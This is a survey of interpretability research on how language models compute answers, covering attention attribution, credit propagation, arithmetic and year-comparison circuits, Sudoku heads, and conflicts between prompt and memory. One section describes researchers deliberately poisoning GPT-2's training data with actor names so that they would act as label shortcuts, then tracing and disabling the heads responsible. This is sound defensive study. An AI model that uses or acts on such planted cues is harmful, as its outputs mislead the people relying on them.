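Freezing the attention weights makes it possible to trace what a head copied, but not why it attended there. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph correctly traced the logit of B to the letter B in the prompt, but it did not show why the model copied B instead of A or C.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. A head's attention score, before softmax, is the product of a query from the current position and a key from an earlier one. Both depend on the residual stream. If each stream is written as a sum of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features:

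attention score = Σ (effect of feature i at the current position with feature j at the earlier position)

The full sum also includes constants and errors. Kamath and colleagues connect these scores to the graph by calculating how much each head contributes to each edge. They use features trained on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of heads. However, edges through the MLPs are then no longer exactly linear.

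In the multiple-choice example, the important heads responded to features at the option "1945" that marked it as a correct answer. The researchers changed the model's choice by suppressing those features there and adding them to another option. They could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs.

The extension also helped to distinguish two ways the model might check a statement. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the stated colour was correct, and others if it was not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the word in the question.

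Attention weights also depend on competition between positions, which the method does not explain automatically. Self-repair complicates the tests. To stop the model from completing a second "Aunt" with "Sally", the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all other heads, presumably because those heads could no longer compensate.

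### Passing credit back through one run

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, present UNPACK, which needs no transcoder, gradients or second prompt to produce its scores. It starts with each part's direct contribution to the logit difference in a single run and passes this credit backwards:

1. Divide a head's credit among the positions it read, and an MLP's credit among its neurons, according to what each added to the output.
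2. Pass a neuron's credit to the earlier parts that supplied its input.
3. Pass one-third of a head's credit to the parts that shaped its query, one-third to those that shaped the key, and one-third to those that supplied the information it copied, known as the value.
4. Repeat until all paths reach the prompt tokens.

The equal thirds are a convention. Dividing credit in proportion to contributions is also unstable when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two parts contribute +5.0 and −4.9, the total is 0.1, and their shares would be 50 and −49 times the credit being divided. UNPACK prevents this by dividing by at least 80% of the sum of the absolute values, here 7.92. The shares become 0.63 and −0.62, which are stable but no longer add up to 1. Without this limit, the token rankings were little better than random in a small test.

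Chen and colleagues checked the method against the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. On 100 prompts, Chen's group started from the receiving heads and ranked the earlier heads that fed them, leaving out layer 0.

| Claimed link | Found in | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 95% | 1 |
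| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 96% | 2 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads' keys | 98% | 3 |

UNPACK also ranked the inputs to the name movers' queries and keys separately. The S-inhibition heads ranked first for the queries, but for the keys they appeared in only 48% of cases, with a median rank of 10.

Leaving out layer 0 matters a great deal, because researchers relying only on a ranking that included it would have looked in the wrong part of the model. When Chen and colleagues traced credit back from the name movers by all three routes, five layer-0 heads received about 55% of it, and the strongest S-inhibition head received 1.5%.

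Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on sentences with three different names to see which credit depended on the task. The layer-0 heads still appeared every time, but heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often. One duplicate-token head's share of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. They suggest that layer-0 parts behave like a constant, contributing to every prompt whether or not the task is present.

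This comparison is useful but can miss relevant parts. Two of the circuit's three duplicate-token heads are in layer 0, and the share of one rose from 10.8% to 14.7% when the repeated name was absent. Discarding every part that keeps its credit would discard heads that path patching had identified. The comparison also requires a suitable control prompt, which not every task has.

To test the credit assigned to prompt tokens, the researchers set the tokens' embeddings to zero in order of credit and measured how quickly the target token's probability fell. On 300 sentences, UNPACK's rankings did slightly better than AttnLRP's, and both did far better than random ones. The choice of starting score mattered much more than the choice between the two methods. AttnLRP passed the test on 99% of sentences when it explained the target's logit minus the average logit, but on only 6% when it explained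 the raw logit. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, mostly because of an offset shared by all tokens.

### Which question an attribution answers

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that an attribution has no definite meaning until the researcher specifies the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output of interest, how the model generates it, and which parts of the text can receive credit.

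Nguyen tested how the choice of score affects attribution in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, using 120 factual questions. The attribution method, Integrated Gradients, moves all embeddings from zero to their real values in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. The table compares the resulting rankings of prompt tokens for the same chosen answer token. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings have the same order.

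| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The first discrepancy follows from the softmax formula. With ∇ for the gradient,

∇ log p(a) = ∇z(a) − Σ p(v) ∇z(v)

A word that raises every logit equally affects the logit of a but not its log-probability. The gradient of the probability is p(a) times the gradient of the log-probability, so the two gradients rank the words identically at any single point. But p(a) changes along the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so applying the method to the probability gives more weight to steps where p(a) is higher.

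Comparing two tokens removes part of this ambiguity. The difference between their logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so both have the same gradient and give the same attribution. The difference between their probabilities can still give a different attribution.

Integrated Gradients should also produce scores that add up to the total change in the logit. In OLMoE they often did not, because the model sends each token to a few of its many MLPs, and that selection can change abruptly along the integration path. With 200 steps, the median discrepancy was 47% of the change, and it fell to 17% when Nguyen held the selection fixed. The rankings were still useful, since removing the highest-ranked tokens first lowered the answer token's score faster than removing tokens in random order for 91% of answer tokens.

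The choice of which words can receive credit can also cause confusion, because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", so an attribution over the whole text may give them most of the credit. Concluding from this that the English sentence mattered little is a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. When only the prompt can receive credit, the credit for "noir" concentrates on "black".

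In the OLMoE experiment, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total credit, in absolute value, and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen excluded the earlier output by keeping it at its real value throughout the calculation, the ranking of prompt tokens also changed, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one.

This second ranking shows how the prompt affects a token given what the model has already written. It leaves out any influence the prompt had by shaping that earlier text. To include that influence, one can attribute the log-probability of the whole output (the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities) to the prompt alone. But that sum mixes the token that decides a particular choice with all the others.

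## Which rules models use for numbers and constraints, 2023 to 2026

Attribution to prompt words can show that a model used the number 32, but not how. The model might copy 32, add one to it or favour any larger number. Each rule makes different numbers likely, so researchers who study arithmetic often record the logits of every candidate value across many inputs.

### Predicting a later year

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The tokenizer splits most such years into two tokens, so the model's next token completes the end year, and any number from 33 to 99 makes sense. They generated 10,000 such prompts, varying the noun, century and start year.

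Because many answers are right, they compared two groups of candidates instead of two tokens:

probability difference = Σ p(y) for y after the start year − Σ p(y) for all other y

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817. A model that always answered 99 would score 1 without using the start year. Hanna and colleagues therefore also subtracted the probability of the year just before the start from that of the year just after it. The difference averaged 0.06, so there was a visible step at the start year. The probabilities fell again 15 to 20 years after the start, probably because wars and pilgrimages rarely last longer.

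The study used path patching to find the parts responsible, with comparison prompts whose start year ended in 01. After patching, a part that normally raises the logits of years after 32 instead raises those of years after 01, many of which are wrong. The largest direct contributions came from the last four MLPs (layers 8 to 11, counting from 0) and one attention head. Further patching found seven heads, including that one, that bring the start year to the final position, where the MLPs can use it.

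When everything outside this circuit received the 01 prompt, the probability difference was still 0.727. When the circuit received the 01 prompt and the rest of the model received the real prompt, the difference was −0.366, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones.

Hanna and colleagues then tabulated how much each part adds to the logit of every end year for each start year. The heads they plotted raise the logit of the start year itself. After 1732, such a head raises the logit of 32, which is a wrong answer, so comparing 33 with 32 would make the head look harmful. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of all the years after the start year, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50. MLP 8 affects the answer mostly through the later MLPs.

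A single neuron cannot produce this pattern because its output vector is fixed. The neuron shifts the years' logits in the same proportions whatever the start year, so it cannot move the cut-off from one year to another. Several neurons together can move it, as in this invented example with two neurons and three possible end years.

| Start year | Neuron A adds to 30, 50, 70 | Neuron B adds to 30, 50, 70 | Sum |
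|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 40 | −2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −2, 0, 0 |
| 60 | −2, 0, 0 | 0, −2, 0 | −2, −2, 0 |

In GPT-2 small, the ten most important neurons of MLP 10 add up to a rough greater-than pattern, and including more neurons sharpens it.

The year circuit also works on some other prompts. The table shows the percentage of GPT-2's performance that remains when only that circuit receives the real prompt. YY stands for the number that varies.

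| Prompt | GPT-2 small's answer | Parts used |
|---|---|---|
| "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Larger than YY | Year circuit (98.8%) |
| A price that ranges from $17YY to $17 | Larger than YY | Year circuit (88.9%) |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Larger than YY | Year circuit (67.8%) and others |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | YY, wrongly | Other heads and MLPs |
| "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Larger than YY, wrongly | Year circuit |
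| "from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Larger than YY, wrongly | Year circuit |

For the number sequence, adding one more MLP and two heads brought the figure to 90.3%. The errors show that the model's rule is something like "in a sentence about a range, favour numbers above the one given", whether that number starts or ends the range. Hanna and colleagues could not determine whether the MLPs calculate which years are later or have memorised a list for each start year.

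Experiments need to vary the start year as well as the end year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* revisits the task using the features that replace neurons in attribution graphs. Goodfire's researchers chose features from a single prompt with the start year 1711. The feature that contributed most to the answer 18 raises the logits of numbers above 12 and lowers those of smaller numbers, so on that prompt it looks like a greater-than feature. But when they varied the start year, the feature's contributions did not clearly depend on it, and the feature would raise the logit of 62 even for a start year ending in 90. Another feature was active only for start years ending in 06 to 14.

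### A default answer and the evidence against it

When there are only two candidates, varying the input can still reveal the form of the rule. One example is a toy one-layer transformer trained to subtract numbers from 0 to 99. Given "46−16=", it has to write a sign and then a number, here +30. For a first number a and a second number b, its two sign logits roughly follow

plus logit ≈ P − m × max(0, b − a)

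minus logit ≈ M + m × max(0, b − a)

where P, M and m are constants and P is larger than M. While a is at least as large as b, both logits are flat and plus leads. As b grows beyond a, minus rises in a straight line and plus falls by the same amount. The model has evidence for minus but none for plus, which is simply the default.

Setting the embeddings of both numbers to zero confirms this. The remaining constants give the plus token a logit of 18.6 and the minus token a logit of 6.21, so the model always answers plus. Its accuracy on the sign is then 50.5%, the share of pairs in which a is at least as large as b.

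The relevant neurons receive an input of the form c × (a − b) + k and output zero when it is negative. For one of them, c is −0.024 and k is 0.126, so it is active when a − b is below 5.25. It therefore starts adding evidence for minus while a is still slightly larger than b. The formulas above leave out this early start, which may help minus overcome its initial deficit as soon as b is larger.

Of the 512 neurons, 270 respond appreciably to a − b. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on the sign from 98.5% to 12.7%, while setting the other 242 to zero changed almost nothing. The 12.7% is far below what always answering plus would score, so this ablation must have disturbed more than the evidence for minus. A gentler test, which replaced every neuron's input with its best-fitting straight-line function of a − b, supports the formulas better because accuracy was still 97.9%.

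### Partial rules for addition

Larger models can answer a short sum in a single token. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do this for the four basic operations. It concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

Llama3-8B, for example, completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they put it ahead of the other numbers.

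About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough to produce the right answers. To label a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues calculated its contribution to the correct answer's logit for every pair of input numbers. They then checked whether the pairs with the largest contributions were the ones that fit a simple rule. When they required 60% overlap, they could assign 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. They chose the candidate rules by looking at examples, so other descriptions might fit as well.

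Their ablations provide stronger evidence. Setting all of one rule's neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the prompts that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. They also used the numbers in each prompt and its correct answer to predict which neurons would matter. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons assigned to rules that did not apply.

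In Llama3-8B, the prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of applicable rules. However, the matching neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit on the prompts the model got wrong.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, analysed GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, starting from how the models represent a number. They found that they could approximate the residual stream at a number a using a itself and four pairs of values:

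cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives a position on a dial with T marks. On the ten-mark dial, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Adding these positions gives 15, which is the same position as 5, the last digit of the sum. On the hundred-mark dial, the sum is 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small transformers.

They tested this description by activation patching in GPT-J. Copying the actual residual stream from the first number of a sum into a run with a different first number raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34. Copying only the fitted curve raised it by up to 7.21. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions reached 6.13, and a polynomial reached 3.09. The fitted curve therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses from the first number in addition, but it did worse than the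 statistical summary on some other tasks, such as integer division.

In GPT-J, attention heads bring both numbers to the final position, MLPs 14 to 18 build a representation of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines the numbers using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but could not isolate that step.

The logits of all possible answers, 0 to 198, also support this, because they rise and fall with a period of ten. A simplified calculation shows why dials would have this effect. Suppose the right answer is 95, the four dials have equal weight, and each adds cos(2π(y − 95)/T) to the score of candidate y, where T is the dial's period.

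| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| 95 | 4.00 |
| 85 or 105 | 3.81 |
| 75 or 115 | 3.31 |
| 93 or 97 | 1.49 |
| 94 or 96 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −0.05 |

The closest competitors to 95 are 85 and 105, because three of the four dials have the same reading for all three numbers. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common on sums that require carrying, which suggests that they did not come from failing to carry the one. The logits also fall as the candidate numbers get larger, which would explain why low answers are more common than high ones. This account covers bare sums, and attribution has not explained digit errors in math benchmarks.

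### Rough size and last digit

Ameisen and colleagues, writing in Anthropic's online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the attribution graph estimates the size of the sum, using features for "near 92". In a parallel path for last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

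They tested the two paths by reversing the activation of selected features:

- Reversing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98. The tens digit survived, as it should if another path supplies it.
- Reversing those for "ends in 9" gave 91.
- Reversing the features for the pair 6 and 9 spread the model's output over a range of about five numbers.

The wrong digits are hard to interpret. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9, but by the same logic the second test should have given 92.

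The features for specific pairs of digits are there for a mathematical reason. A feature becomes active when its input is positive, and in the simplest case that input is one amount from the first number plus another from the second. Writing f(x, y) for the input when the numbers are x and y,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the model needs an intermediate step.

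Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the publication year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the first volume appeared ends in 9. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. When they asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, which does not match the paths they had traced.

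### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

These accounts partly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that is active when a sum ends in 5 is one of Nikankin's partial rules and also responds to one position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's ten-mark dial. Claude's estimate of rough size resembles the neurons that respond to ranges of results. Ameisen and colleagues think their findings broadly agree with the partial rules and complement the dials, but they also found some important features that the dials cannot describe, such as those for numbers that begin with a particular digit.

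Researchers still disagree about whether the model builds a single representation of the sum that later parts use. If it does, "bag of heuristics" understates the mechanism. The evidence for such a representation is good in GPT-J. In some of its layers, a nine-parameter fit that used only the sum preserved more of the relevant information at the final position than a 27-dimensional statistical summary did. The evidence is weaker in Llama3.1-8B, where Kantamneni and Tegmark think additional algorithms are likely.

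More recent work also finds dials in that Llama model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 that use periodic features to compute a sum. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* reports that some of them specialise in remainders after division by 2 and others in remainders after division by 5. Llama uses the same neurons for questions such as "What month is sixteen months after August?", apparently adding 8 and 16 in base 10 before it names a month. Changing the sum inside the model changes its answer. However, the intervention had to be strong (a scaling factor of 10), which suggests that these neurons do not fully control the answer.

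*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that in models trained from scratch on addition, the way numbers are split into tokens determines whether the periodic structure appears. When each number is one token, several strategies work, and the representation a model learns depends partly on chance. Gemma-2-9B, which writes each digit as a separate token, must also do something that none of these studies describes. The accounts overlap, but each is best read as a description of particular models.

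### Ruling out digits in Sudoku

Unlike the rules of arithmetic, which pick out an answer, the rules of Sudoku mostly exclude answers. Each row, column and three-by-three box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each of the 729 possible placements of a digit in a cell is a separate token. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

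Direct logit attribution showed that many heads in the middle layers each specialise in certain rows, columns or boxes. One head attends to columns 4 to 6. For every cell in one of these columns, it lowers the logit of 5 if the column already contains a 5 and raises it otherwise.

To test whether the heads matter, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the outputs of three of them with averages and measured the logits of illegal placements, which repeat a digit. As a control, they took the same measurement in a region of the same type that the head does not specialise in.

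| Head's region | Change in its own region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

A rise of 1.43 in an illegal placement's logit multiplies its odds by about 4 against any token whose logit stays the same. The control shows that removing just any head doesn't make illegal placements more likely everywhere. However, the test covers only three heads and measures logits rather than how often the model breaks the rules.

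The model's internal representation also follows the rules of the game. From the middle layers, simple classifiers perfectly identified which digits each row, column and box contained, but identified the contents of individual cells only about 80% of the time. When the researchers changed this information to show the model's chosen digit as already present, the model's top choice changed in up to 99% of cases.

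In 98.77% of cases where a cell had only one possible digit left, that digit already had the highest logit of the cell's nine just before the final MLP. The final MLP contains 91 neurons that each detect this situation in one particular cell and raise the logits of all nine digits in that cell almost equally. Comparing two digits in the same cell would therefore give such a neuron a score of about zero.

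The neuron still has a large effect, because it helps decide which cell the model fills next. On boards with two such cells, disabling the neuron for the model's chosen cell lowered the probability of the placement there by 0.59, while the logit of the correct placement in the other cell rose slightly. A logit difference shows this effect only if the contrast token comes from another cell.

These results come from one small model trained on a single kind of puzzle. The solutions it learned from always fill cells that have only one possible digit left before trying anything harder, so it is unsurprising that the model has neurons for such cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow do not fully explain how the heads come to attend to particular rows, columns or boxes.

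### What a single pair of logits hides

The parts of a model that seem important depend on the contrast token, as with prompt words. *Logit Prisms* examines how Gemma-2b completes "7+2=" with 9. The MLP in layer 16 raises 9 far above the other digits, although none of its most active neurons strongly favours 9 alone. One neuron separates odd digits from even ones, one raises 7, another lowers 7, and two produce wave-like patterns across the digits, but the sum of their effects peaks at 9.

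The odd-even neuron would receive a lot of credit if the contrast token were 8, but very little if it were 7, because 7 and 9 are both odd. The neurons that single out 7 would then matter more. Each attribution would be correct for its own pair, but only the contributions to all ten digits show how the neurons combine.

A single pair of candidate tokens also fits many rules. Suppose a model is given "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and assigns 33 a higher logit than 31. Three simple rules would all predict this, but their predictions differ for other candidates and other start years.

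| Rule | 33 against 31 | 33 against 60 | 33 against 31 when the start year is 1745 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any later year | 33 | Equal | Equal |
| The next year | 33 | 33 | Equal |
| The larger number | 33 | 60 | 33 |

The extra candidates cost almost nothing, because every run already produces their logits. Each additional start year needs another run.

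## What decides when the prompt offers several answers, 2023 to 2026

In the arithmetic studies, each prompt had one right answer or one range of right answers. With other prompts, two sources give different answers. A document may contradict what the model learned in training, or a user may contradict the developer's instructions. If each candidate answer could have come from only one source, the sign of the logit difference shows which source the model followed, and attribution can show which parts of the model favoured that source's answer.

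### A remembered fact against a statement in the prompt

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can take "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. They built 10,000 of these prompts from facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement, so a model that answered "Google" could otherwise recall "Apple".

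GPT-2 small gave the token from the prompt the higher logit in 96% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%. In GPT-2 small, both logits rose from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 at the end, and the gap between them opened after the fifth layer. To find its source, Ortu and colleagues calculated for every attention layer and every MLP

contribution = logit added to "Google" − logit added to "Apple"

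The attention layers almost always contributed more than the MLPs, and the first five layers contributed almost nothing. The last attention layer was an exception, contributing about −0.8 in favour of "Apple".

Two heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, accounted for about 70% of everything that favoured the fact. They attend to "Google" and lower its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05 respectively, rather than attending to "iPhone" and raising the logit of "Apple", so they do not seem to supply the fact themselves. They are the two negative name movers from the indirect object circuit, and McDougall and colleagues had already explained the first as a head that suppresses copying. If the prompt had correctly named Apple, the same heads would presumably have lowered the logit of "Apple".

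Removing both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the heads' attention from the final position to "Google" by five, which raised the share from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%. These are best cases, because the researchers tried four multipliers and kept the one that produced the most factual answers. The intervention confirms that the heads affect the answer, but it works by making the model less likely to choose a word from the prompt rather than by improving its memory.

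The outcome also depends on how similar the two candidate answers are. Pythia-6.9B preferred the fact in almost 45% of cases when they were very similar words. Every prompt used the same "Redefine:" format, so other heads might be involved when, for example, a news article contradicts the model's memory. Ortu and colleagues note that earlier work with prompts about capital cities found more heads that promote the fact and had trouble increasing factual answers by scaling attention.

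### From an option's content to its letter

A multiple-choice question adds a step, because the model has to choose an option and then write its letter. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that these are separate skills. On the MMLU exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model scored 26% when they compared the four letters and 32% when they compared the texts of the options. Guessing would give 25%. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%.

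They studied the larger model on six topics that it handled well. With four candidates, they had no single contrast token, so they used

net contribution = logit added to the correct letter − average logit added to A, B, C and D

A part that raises all four letters equally scores zero. Of the model's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. To test this group, the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 parts with those from another question that had a different correct letter. The model then mostly answered with the other question's letter.

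The effects of single parts were less predictable. The two parts with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects when patched alone, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this.

The most informative heads, called correct letter heads, attend from the final position to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. Each letter comes before the text of its option, and a transformer position cannot draw on later text, so the position of "B" contains nothing about what option B says. The correct letter heads therefore rely on other heads, called content gatherers, which attend from the final position to the text of the right option. The content gatherers pass on which option it is, and the correct letter heads use this to find the matching letter.

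The match depends on the product of a query from the final position and a key from each letter's position. Lieberum and colleagues split both into an average over many prompts (q̄ and k̄) and a deviation from it (δq and δk):

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

The first two terms are the same for every letter in a prompt, so they cannot favour one. The third could favour the right letter if that letter had a feature the others lacked and the heads always attended to that feature. But only the fourth contained significant information about the right answer. The heads therefore seem to attend to a particular letter position, which changes with the question.

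Three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to reproduce the heads' behaviour on ordinary questions. The researchers guessed that these dimensions encode a place in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the labels. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss in the model's predictions. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did the task poorly and the heads did not appear to help. Replacing the line breaks between options with semicolons made no significant difference. So the heads use something like list position, but also something tied to the letters A to D.

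### When the letter is settled

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) looked for the layer at which the answer letter is fixed in Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They ran the same question twice, ordering the options so that the right answer was A in one run and B in the other. They then copied the residual stream at the final position from the B run into the A run, one layer at a time.

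In Olmo, copying it before layer 24 mostly left the answer at A, but copying it at layer 24 switched the answer to B. Patching individual heads showed that a single head in that layer accounted for the effect. The logit lens, which reads the letters' logits from intermediate layers, showed the right letter's logit rising above the others mainly at layers 26, 27 and 29. Relying on the logit lens alone would therefore have placed the choice a few layers too late. The late attention layers separated the letters' logits, while the MLPs raised all four by similar amounts.

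When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate layers gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D. The model switched abruptly to the prompt's labels at layer 29, and Qwen made a similar switch at layer 23. Layer 29 was also decisive when Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between prompts that had the right option in the same position but used different symbols. They suggest that Olmo selects the answer's position at layer 24 and its symbol at layer 29.

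The experiments used the best model in each family and applied patching only to questions that the model answered correctly. The results therefore describe how these models write the letter of an option they have already identified, but do not explain how a model comes to prefer the wrong option.

### Marks for the correct answer

In a simpler account of multiple choice, the model marks the right option while reading it, and later attention heads attend to that mark. Kamath and colleagues found features of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and moving them to another option changed the answer. But this account cannot explain prompts that put the options before the question, because the model reads the options without the information needed to identify the correct one. It also cannot explain how a model answers which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, because the model cannot mark the first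 hand as the winner before the second appears.

A later test compared question-first and options-first prompts in three Llama models, each on a task where its accuracy was above 90% in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, correctly answered 98.6% of a set of easy science questions with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. The attention heads that made the largest direct contributions to the right letter were nearly identical in the two orders, and the top heads had the same ranking. When the options come first, the model can't mark the right one as it reads them because it hasn't yet seen the question. Such marks are therefore unlikely to be the main mechanism when the question comes first.

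This evidence is indirect. The same late heads could respond to marks when marks exist and to other information when they do not, and a list of direct contributions omits the earlier heads that would show the difference. The test also did not intervene on the heads. It rules out marks as the general explanation in these Llama models, but it does not contradict the finding that Claude uses marks on a prompt where they are possible.

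### Actors' names in film reviews

A prompt can also contain a cue that should not influence the answer. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted such a cue so that they would know what to look for. They trained GPT-2 to label short extracts from film reviews as A for negative or B for positive. They inserted an actor's name into about 0.3% of the training reviews, with one name only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. At test time they put each name into reviews of the opposite sentiment, so that the text favoured one letter and the name favoured the other.

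| Review | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. In negative reviews the name usually beat the text.

To trace the effect, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to compare positive reviews containing the negative name with the same reviews containing a neutral name. Head 2 of layer 11, the last layer, had the largest direct effect on the difference between A and B, and two heads in layer 10 had smaller ones. No MLP had a significant direct effect. The MLPs, especially the first, acted through these heads, apparently by adding what the model had learned about the name to the name's position.

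The researchers then transferred only this path from reviews with the negative name into reviews with a neutral one. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the name itself was present, so the path accounts for a little over half of the effect. With the late heads disabled, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. The repair was less effective for negative reviews with the positive name, which were still labelled correctly only 61.8% of the time, compared with 73.1% with the original names.

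They also turned the finding into a detector for unknown cues. For the heads that most affect the choice of label, it adds up

score of a word = attention to the word × logit difference the head would add by reading it

This score applies the split by source token to two labels. It separated planted names from neutral ones well, but Eshuijs and colleagues point out that a model that bases its label on the review's content may combine that information at the final full stop. The score would then credit the full stop.

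The planted names were unusually clean cues, and the model was small. A large model may spread the cues it learns in ordinary training over many more heads. Controlled training can still create other conflicts, such as one between the latest value in a prompt and the rarest.

### An irrelevant number among the options

People who have just seen an arbitrary number tend to give estimates closer to it, an effect called anchoring. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) studied this effect in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the developers' instruction-tuned versions of both. They took 100 factual questions from an existing anchoring collection and gave each nine numerical options. For example, the options for a question whose answer is 27 days ran from 15 to 49. An irrelevant sentence before the question described a slot machine that showed either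 the lowest or the highest number. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens.

The target token is the letter of the correct option, and the contrast token is the letter of the option that matches the irrelevant number. The table shows the average change in the difference between their logits when the number replaces the Xs.

| Model | Low number | High number |
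|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.78 | −1.41 |

Every change raises the odds of the irrelevant number over the right option. A change of −7.10 multiplies those odds by about 1,200, and a change of −0.12 by only 1.13. The right option can stay ahead in either case, so the change in the difference is more informative here than the sign of the difference.

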